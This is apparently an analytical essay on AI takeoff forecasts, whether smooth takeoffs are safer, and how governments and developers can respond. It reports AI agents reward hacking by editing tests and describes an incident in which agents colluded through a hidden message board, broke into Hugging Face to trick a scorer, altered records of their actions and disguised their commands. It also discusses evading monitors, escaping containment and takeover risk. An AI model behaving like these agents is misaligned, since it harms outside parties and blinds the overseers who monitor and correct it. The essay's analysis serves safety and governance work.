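Christiano estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year "on the current development trajectory, if we do not slow." In the same interview with Patel, he put the risk of an AI takeover during that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers went at full speed. Because only the takeover figure allows for some slowing, we can't divide it by the superintelligence figure to find how likely he thinks a takeover would be once superintelligence exists.

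In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a transcript of his Hinton Lectures, Christiano (2026) says he thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, with much of that risk coming after the first year. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the risk at roughly 50%. He adds that any such figure is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of similar past events can provide one.

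Christiano's forecast has changed a lot since 2023, when he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that his most obvious past mistake was to expect much slower progress. His recent reasons for changing his mind are how well AI now does on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR's work at Anthropic. The doubling impressed him because it appeared in the overall pace, after any effect of diminishing returns and scarce chips.

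His change of mind is notable because he was the leading defender of a smooth takeoff, though it is consistent with that view.

### The case for later dates

Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is less likely than not, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks dismissing superintelligence in 2027 is clearly a mistake, and that it is also a mistake to make plans that fail if it takes longer.

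Erdil disagrees more fundamentally. He told Patel that the main issue is whether a software intelligence explosion could continue over many factors of ten before fizzling out, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that it could. His estimate of 10% to 20% over three years is equivalent to a constant yearly chance of 3.5% to 7%. That is far below Kokotajlo's estimate for 2027, though the two agreed that even the lower figure warrants serious planning.

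Other critics doubt that tests measure the right thing. Ramez Naam's comparison with real research tasks is one example. Another is Cindy Wu's argument, which Patel discusses in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that most of the work of building AGI consists of turning vague aims into measures that AI can't cheat. If she is right, AI that excels at improving its score on a given measure may still leave people with most of the work.

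Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. Methods that improve one ability have also often improved others. The transformer, for instance, began as a way to translate text. His reply is fairly convincing that AI could find better learning methods, but less convincing that it could do so without people, because somebody still has to notice when a measure no longer tracks what they care about. Patel also accepts much of the sceptics' description of current AI, which he says can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job.

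Mother Jones adds that the past few years of progress came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. It also reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

### Why the surveys give later dates

The survey medians look furthest from the November forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The median of 2050 applies only if that happens. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, it gave about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050 (half of 80%), so its unconditional median is later than 2050.

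The forecasters also use different milestones. The institute's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which makes it more like TED-AI than a SAR, and most of the panel must then agree that it exists. Metaculus's two questions had similar numbers of forecasters, about 1,800 and 1,900, but the forecast dates are four years apart because one kind of AI is harder to build. In AI Impacts' survey, the median date for AI automating all labour was 69 years later than the median date for AI outperforming humans at every task.

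The choice of milestone matters more for forecasters who expect a longer takeoff. Those who expect TED-AI a few months after a SAR will give nearly the same date for both, while those who think AI could master AI research and still take decades to learn law, management and medicine will give a much later date for TED-AI. A disagreement about the length of takeoff can therefore look like a disagreement about timelines.

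METR (2025) found some evidence that forecasts depend on who makes them as well as on how milestones are defined. It asked both experts and superforecasters to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. On that assumption, the experts thought progress would more likely than not triple in speed, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

The forecasters at AI Futures Project work on AI forecasting full time, so they know the evidence well, but people who already expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to choose that job. The superforecasters surveyed earned their records on questions that were answered fairly quickly, so those records are weak evidence of their skill at forecasting decades ahead.

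All three surveys predate METR's report on Anthropic. After August, Lifland's median moved about three years earlier. If the institute's experts moved by the same amount, their median would still be 2047, so survey dates probably explain only a small part of the gap. Differences in definitions and in beliefs about takeoff explain much more, though nobody has asked all these people the same questions at the same time.

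### How long a takeoff do these forecasts imply?

Most forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion think the takeoff will be near the short end of the medium range. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median time from full coding automation to superintelligence as about one year and Lifland's as about two. Those times include the step from an AC to a SAR, which comes before takeoff as defined here. If that step took a third of the time, the takeoff itself would last about eight months by Kokotajlo's median and 16 months by Lifland's.

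In August, the authors changed their model to include the time needed to train new systems after the software improves, which lowered their estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. The November forecast still implies a short gap between the first two stages. If a SAR arrived in July 2027, TED-AI would have to follow within six months to arrive before 2028, and the authors put the chance of that at 35% to 65%. Reaching artificial superintelligence would take longer, so the whole takeoff could still last more than six months.

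Christiano's one-in-three scenario leaves less time for takeoff, because superintelligence would have to arrive by November 2027 and AI had not yet reached the SAR level in November 2026. If AI reached that level in May 2027, takeoff would take at most six months. This is the fast part of Christiano's forecast, not his median, and he hasn't said what he expects in the other two-thirds of cases.

Patel expects a year of AI-led research to produce as much progress as the period between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026. By the end of that year, AI would be as generally capable as people and on its way to surpassing them at everything. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his forecast that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. This description fits a takeoff of one to two years, though he doesn't say when the takeoff would end.

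Erdil describes a software intelligence explosion as perhaps ten years of progress in six months, but thinks it is unlikely. His median for full automation is 2040, so he seems to expect a long period in which AI is very useful but people are still necessary. The surveys have no figure for takeoff because each question covers a single milestone.

### The record of *AI 2027*

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says other team members expected it later and suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. The team therefore expected events to move more slowly than in the scenario.

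In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Different ways of averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They raised the overall figure to about 75% in July and estimated 70% to 90% in August.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
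|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They found that METR's 80% time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central simulation of the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks almost exactly right when compared with the simulation, but much too aggressive when compared with the published graph.

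In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 28 and the takeoff runs from August 2027 to December 2028. At 65%, it runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a further delay because the growth of computing power and research staff would slow, and in February their adjusted dates for the takeoff were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

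An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that events in September 2025 were about a month behind the scenario. A one-month delay in the first six months means a pace of about 83%, which is faster than 65% but still slower than the scenario. The author also noted that these were the easiest predictions to check.

Second Thoughts makes the most important criticism of the 65% grade, which is that much of it came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's uplift to AI research was only 17% of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate. Uplift drives the scenario's takeoff, so the scenario was doing worst on the measure that matters most. In reply, one of the graders pointed to AI companies' revenue, which had since risen above the prediction.

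In November, nine months after the grading, the same group concluded that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have become much more useful during 2026, but part of the reversal may come from a change of method. The February grade relied on the group's own estimate of how much AI helped research staff, while the November grade relied on METR's estimate for overall progress at one company.

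### Forecasts that moved, and forecasts that missed

Kokotajlo pushed his dates back during 2025 and brought them forward during 2026. His median for an AC was late 2029 in January 2026, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. Some of these changes came from new data, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

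Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also revised his forecasts in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, because it now seemed to need a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. According to thezvi, he thought AI's help might make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's estimate was well above that range.

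Forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to evidence, but revisions this large are a reason for caution. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for an AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and a forecast that wide can move by several years when one important measurement changes.

Forecasters have made errors in both directions. In a survey about AI in 2025, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

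Ajeya Cotra's older forecast, which compared AI training with biological systems, shows how one wrong input can spoil a careful model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that found her estimates of spending and computation per dollar fairly close. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become about 4 times as efficient at the rate she expected and about 240 times as efficient at the actual rate.

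Forecasters have underestimated general capability and revenue more often than they have overestimated them. They have overestimated progress on some tests and, at least until 2026, how much AI helps research. This record is some reason to move the surveys' dates earlier, but it doesn't show that the AI Futures Project's dates are right.

### Did forecasters overreact in November?

METR's report justifies earlier dates, but probably not most of the change. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the main result as a rise from about 15 index points a year to about 29. But the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1 times, would add only a point or two to the 15, too little to notice. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge which estimate is best.

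How far a forecaster should change her forecast depends on how much she trusted her earlier view. As an invented example, suppose she gave a 4% chance that AI-attributable acceleration had reached 1.7. If it had, there was an 80% chance that METR would report roughly what it did. If it hadn't, there was still a 15% chance that METR would report the same thing because of noise and mistakes. Bayes' rule then raises her 4% to only 18%. If the chance of a misleading result were 5% instead, she should go to 40%. A surprising measurement should therefore also make her doubt the measurement. The filtered AI Futures Model does not account for this doubt, because it keeps only simulations in which the acceleration really is 1.7.

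Lifland and colleagues could answer that the August model never deserved so much trust. A forecaster who started at 20% instead of 4% would reach 57% even with the higher error rate. They also had other evidence. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which fits METR's finding. But that evidence comes from the same company and was already public before the November revision.

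Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, by contrast, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, and that it published richer data than Anthropic did. OpenAI's researchers still considered AI's help very valuable. Anthropic's speed-up is a poor guide to the whole industry if the company was partly catching up with its rivals. But if Anthropic has found a better way to use AI in research, it could reach a SAR first whatever happens at OpenAI. The difference between the two companies therefore lowers the chance of a SAR in 2027 but doesn't make it small.

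Mowshowitz also thinks there has been "too much updating", though he believes some people were only catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. His probability of somewhat under 50% for a SAR in 2027 is easier to defend than one above 50%, because it doesn't require both that METR's central estimate is right and that its cause persists.

A quiet 2027 would count against the more aggressive forecasts without refuting them. thezvi, in *AI #194*, compares this with Nate Silver's 2016 election forecast, which gave Donald Trump a real chance and would have deserved to lose only a little credibility if Hillary Clinton had won. If we start out trusting two forecasters equally, and one gives a SAR a 60% chance in 2027 while the other gives it 5%, a year without a SAR should lower our trust in the first from 50% to about 30%. Our trust should fall less if companies pause development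 for several months, because the first forecaster assumed that they wouldn't.

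## Is a smooth takeoff safer than an abrupt one?

A smooth takeoff is probably safer than an abrupt one of the same length, because people can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the ones that come next. How much safer depends on whether people act on what they learn. OpenAI missed or dismissed several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

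### Why smoothness should help

Developers can only test systems that already exist. If a new model is only slightly stronger than its predecessor, tests of the old model are a fair guide to the new one. After a jump worth two years of progress, developers would have to rely on tests of a much weaker system. If the new system were also too powerful to control, they could not try again. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, notes that the possibility of a very fast takeoff makes it much more important to get an AI's values right on the first try.

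Weaker systems also tend to fail in less harmful ways. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. In early 2026, a typical case was a single agent editing a test so that its work would pass. Such incidents do little harm and give developers a chance to fix the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies by late July.

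Developers hope to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This works best if the generations are close in ability, as they would be in a smooth takeoff, and if checking safety research is much easier than doing it. A smooth takeoff also helps officials, because they can point to real incidents instead of predictions.

A smooth takeoff may also prevent any one group from gaining control. According to *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, Paul Christiano's reasoning seems to be that the runners-up could fight back fairly effectively because their AI would be almost as capable as the leader's. The disadvantage is that more organisations would then have powerful AI that they could misuse or fail to control.

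### The argument for starting early

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the safest combination is short timelines and a slow takeoff. He said an early start would make it easier for companies to coordinate and would reduce the hardware overhang, the chips ready to run a newly capable AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the best version of this argument that two writers from outside OpenAI could make, though they did not fully accept it.

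They concede that a late start followed by an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. Their argument therefore also requires that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, and that time gained during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it. To support the first claim, they point out that there were only a handful of leading companies, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk. For the second, they argue that during takeoff researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, while regulators and the public responded to AI they could see.

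One commenter on the post guessed that a pause would gain six months now but lose three months later. On those figures, rushing ahead is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research, which would strongly favor rushing. But if giving up the same six months added only two weeks to takeoff, each of those weeks would have to be worth more than twelve earlier ones.

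A third reader objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. They can only choose how fast to work, without knowing which kind of world they are in. The reader imagined one world where takeoff can be fast and AI is hard to make safe, so rushing cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs matter and safety is merely tricky, so rushing raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with rushing and 3% without. That advantage depends on the assumed rise to 50%, for which there is no direct evidence.

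### What 2025 and 2026 did to the argument

Companies shortened timelines partly by buying enormous numbers of chips, which undermines the claim that an early start leaves less hardware for AI to use. They could switch chips from serving customers to running AI researchers once those researchers were good enough. Suppose that, in the feedback model used earlier to estimate the length of takeoff, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress 41% faster. Quadrupling the stock of chips before AI takes over research would then halve the time each later doubling of software quality takes, shortening a 23-month takeoff to less than a year.

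Waiting would be no better if companies kept buying chips in the meantime. The overhang argument therefore supports slowing hardware growth more clearly than it supports speeding up AI. One reader of the post suggested that limits on hardware might be easier to coordinate than limits on software, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

AI's growing role in research is a second problem for the overhang argument, because a software intelligence explosion requires no additional hardware. If METR is right that AI is the main cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up, companies that develop AI early to avoid an overhang also make that acceleration happen sooner. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when AI arrives early, but the overhang argument depends on early development making takeoff slower.

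Coordination has gone somewhat better. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But President Trump refused to put "on brakes", citing America's lead over China. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at a hearing that month disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Caution at only a few companies helps less if their government thinks it is in a race.

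Overall, the events of these two years don't weaken the case for a slow, smooth takeoff, but they do weaken the claim that hurrying is a way to get one.

### Smooth growth can outrun safeguards

Safeguards can fall behind without any jump in capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI can do and what people can monitor, limit and stop. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if both grow smoothly.

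Suppose a company needs six months to find a weakness in its safeguards and fix it. If AI capability doubles every four months, the fix arrives one and a half doublings late. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every two months, the fix arrives three doublings late. The company can avoid falling further behind only if AI speeds up its safety work as much as its other research.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap does not always mean that people have lost control, because the safeguards may have started with a large margin. The gap may also be dangerous already, even if it stays constant.

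Tests of weaker systems can also mislead. If AIs behave well only until they can hide their actions, as Yudkowsky suggests they might, developers could see a long series of reassuring results from systems almost as capable as the dangerous one. A smooth takeoff makes the next system's abilities easier to predict, but its behaviour could still change suddenly.

### A lead of a few months can grow

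In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the idea that a gradual takeoff would keep rivals evenly matched. Sotala, following Nick Bostrom, defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. According to Kokotajlo, people who doubted that one group could gain such an advantage expected other projects to stay only slightly behind and form coalitions against the leader.

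Kokotajlo argued from history that if a technological lead of about 30 years could once let a country overpower its rivals, a lead of four months to three years might be enough when technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast. The leader could preserve its lead by keeping discoveries secret. The argument fails if secrets also leak at least ten times as fast.

He soon found a serious flaw in one of his main arguments and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The historical comparison is also loose. A modern country sent back 30 years would lose the foreign suppliers its army depends on, and an AI company likewise depends on other firms for chips and electricity.

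The feedback model gives another reason to take small leads seriously, because a constant lead in time can become a large lead in software efficiency without either project making a sudden jump. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, always three months behind. In the 23-month takeoff from the earlier worked example (p = 1.2), the leader's software is about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's after three months and about five times as efficient at the end. With stronger feedback (p = 1.5), takeoff lasts 13 months and the leader's software is about 65 times as efficient at the end.

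A coalition with five times as many chips could make up for a fivefold disadvantage in efficiency, though perhaps not for having less intelligent AI. Making up for a 65-fold disadvantage would be much harder. Stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, could close the gap faster. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing them from American companies. Such theft would be a serious security failure, but it would also make it harder for one company or country to get far ahead.

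Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, two guests argue that AI might improve a country's ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, but that it would remain extremely difficult to be nearly certain of success because nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target. If a first strike destroyed 95% of 200 warheads, ten would survive. The threat of retaliation protects nuclear powers from one another, but it does much less to stop a company or an AI from gaining control within its own country.

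### Losing influence without a jump

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose their influence gradually, even without a sudden advance in AI. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and firms depend on them to work. This gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI replaced them in one role after another, each replacement could be sensible for whoever made it, while governments and firms found it easier to ignore people.

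According to Sienicki and Sienicki, handing over decisions leads to a permanent loss of control only when people no longer have a realistic way to reverse it, such as the right to overrule AI, the ability to replace it, or institutions that can change the arrangement. They add that people could lose all of these and still be prosperous. A takeoff of a year or two may be too short for the whole process, but people could give up important powers in that time and find later that they can't take them back.

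A smooth takeoff might make it harder to resist giving AI more authority, because people can get used to each small change and no single month forces them to decide how much authority it should have. However, public opinion in 2026 is evidence that people don't simply get used to AI progress. 80,000 Hours reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll at the November elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This widespread worry had not yet produced a federal law.

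### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the attack did not improve their scores.

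Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was surprised by how much worse this incident was than earlier ones. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and others that tried to alter records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts her team studied contained commands disguised as other commands. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is her impression, not a measurement, but it shows how a steady rise in capability can come with a steep rise in the seriousness of failures. Many agents working together did things that nobody would have expected from the earlier, isolated cheats.

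OpenAI had warnings early enough to act on them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know about the message board. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered its role only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

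OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The weaker failures had provided the information that a smooth takeoff is supposed to provide, but it didn't reach anyone who both understood its importance and could stop the tests.

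After the attack became public, OpenAI paused some training and began requiring monitors for all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A new central system can halt a model within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In September a monitor detected that a model had contacted an outside chatbot during training, and OpenAI paused training again.

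That September incident is evidence that detection improved but containment still failed. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security alone could prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). No court has tested that claim yet. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that every major AI company had identified the same problem.

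Outside oversight changed more slowly. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, who will get what ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls deep access to its internal models and systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. A bill was introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, but it was still in committee four months later. The bill might not have applied to the attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

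OpenAI heeded the warning, but only after its agents had harmed another company. Cotra fears that people may not get another warning as clear. These agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and she thinks they could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. If she is right, visible failures could become rarer as AI becomes more dangerous, even in a perfectly smooth takeoff.

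### Information and time

A smooth takeoff gives people more information, but they also need time to use it. A smooth takeoff lasting three weeks would pass through every level of capability, but OpenAI took about eight weeks just to understand what its agents had done after it first saw the message board. A two-year takeoff made up of two large leaps would leave plenty of time between them, but tests before each leap would provide little information about the systems that came after it.

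A medium-speed takeoff provides some time by definition, but it provides the information only if it is also smooth, as AI progress has mostly been so far. Four months passed between OpenAI's discovery of its role and its agreements with outside evaluators. That would be two-thirds of a six-month takeoff, but only a ninth of a three-year one.

Most of the time to respond would also come early, while AI was weakest and the evidence of danger least alarming. In the 23-month example, the first five doublings take 15 months and the last five take eight, so people would have the least time once the evidence was hard to dispute.

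## What can governments and developers do in a takeoff of months to a few years?

In a medium-speed takeoff, governments and developers would depend heavily on what they had prepared beforehand. A parliament that began work on a new AI law at the start of an 18-month takeoff might still be debating it at the end. Companies can bring in outside evaluators or improve their monitoring within weeks, but only if they have already settled who will do the work and on what terms.

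### How much fits into a takeoff

By Epoch AI's count, the median time between changes of the leading AI model is about seven weeks. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 12 weeks from its first day to publication. If neither interval changed, this is how much would fit into takeoffs of three lengths:

| | 3 months | 18 months | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of the leading model | 2 | 11 | 37 |
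| Audits like METR's, one after another | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| Yearly legislative sessions | Part of one, or none | 1 or 2 | 5 |
| Laws that take three years to pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is based on the EU's AI Act. It took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations. The figure in the first row is probably too low for a takeoff, because faster research would bring new models more often. Even at the present pace, the leading model changes once or twice during an audit as long as METR's.

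Official summaries of the evidence have the same problem. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October its leaders had decided a yearly report was too slow and had published an interim update. In those nine months, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25%.

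If an 18-month takeoff ran from July 2027 to December 2028, some existing AI laws would take effect only partway through it. July 2027 is the middle of the year in which AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the start. The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI, which lawmakers postponed in 2026, begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, in the sixth and fourteenth months. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so the first could come in the seventh month. If the takeoff started in January 2027 instead, it would end before the second EU date.

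So several laws would be in force in time, but they cover only part of the problem. The EU's high-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring and lending, and have little to do with AI that speeds up research inside a company. CFG points out that the AI Act does not cover defence or the concentration of power.

Lawmakers would also have little chance to correct a mistake. The US Congress elected in November 2026 sits until January 2029, so it would be the only one in office during this takeoff. New York's legislature usually finishes its yearly session in June and would have one regular session to respond. Before a takeoff, legislators could pass a law that gives an agency the power to act during one and to update the technical details.

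### Why thresholds are hard to apply to smooth growth

AI companies' safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model's abilities or the pace of research pass a stated threshold. A sudden jump would leave no doubt that a company had crossed its threshold, but with smooth growth a company can spend months close to it, and small choices about measurement then decide whether it has crossed.

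Anthropic reached this position in 2026. Its threshold for automated research is met if the pace of progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter, because nobody can measure the pace that precisely. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up in October was anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

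Anthropic had also changed the definition of the threshold in its August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes a general move from simple statements to more specific ones. Specific wording can remove ambiguity, but a change made when the company is close to the threshold makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company or the threshold has moved. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had already judged that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

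The public did not learn until 5 November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the line 16 weeks earlier. Anthropic had finished training two more models by then. Soon afterwards, according to Rodriguez, the company stated in a new filing for its share sale that it had crossed the line, based on the current pace and what it expected of its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications. Anthropic had planned to make its AI much harder to steal by this point, and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development.

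Such doubt can last for months. Suppose the speed-up rises by 0.1 a month, and any measurement of it can be wrong by 0.5 in either direction. If the threshold is 2, a company that measures exactly 2 may have crossed it five months ago or may cross it five months from now. That ten-month range is more than half of an 18-month takeoff.

A company should therefore act on the range of plausible values and not wait for its best estimate to reach the threshold. It could commit to acting once there is a one in five chance that the pace has doubled. It would often act too early under this rule, since four times out of five the pace would not yet have doubled when it acted. The rule therefore suits measures that the company won't much regret, such as better security. For measures it might regret more, such as a long pause, it could require a higher probability.

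The trigger also has to come early enough for the safeguards to be ready. If they take six months to build and the speed-up rises by 0.1 a month, work must start when the speed-up is 1.4 to finish by the time it reaches 2. If the measurement could also be 0.5 too low, the company should start when it measures 0.9. That is before it can see any speed-up, so in practice the company should build the safeguards now.

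Someone also has to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic measured its own progress, wrote the definition and judged whether it had met it. METR could disagree in public but couldn't change the result. A better rule would have an outside body decide, and would treat the threshold as crossed unless the company can show otherwise. This would give outsiders power over a company's most important decisions on the basis of uncertain measurements, but the measurements are just as uncertain when the company decides, and the company has far more to gain from a late decision than an outside body does.

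### Evaluators inside companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it improves its models, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express.

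Evaluators are the quickest option to put in place, and the experience at Anthropic suggests that better access changes what they find. METR's October review of another part of the August report was fairly light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The team that studied the pace of research had internal data and interviews, and it reached a conclusion that readers of the public report could not have. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote in a public post reproduced by ETV Bharat that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

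The work also needs few people. METR's project used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, so continuous coverage of five companies at the same depth would take about a dozen. The hard part is finding people who understand the work well enough, have no ties to the companies and don't want to work for them.

Even evaluators with full access can look at only a small part of what a developer's AI agents do. Business Today reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Agents in research and engineering made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 20,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. An outside evaluator could check whether the reviewers handled those cases well and could plant test cases to see what the monitors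 miss, but couldn't follow the agents' work directly.

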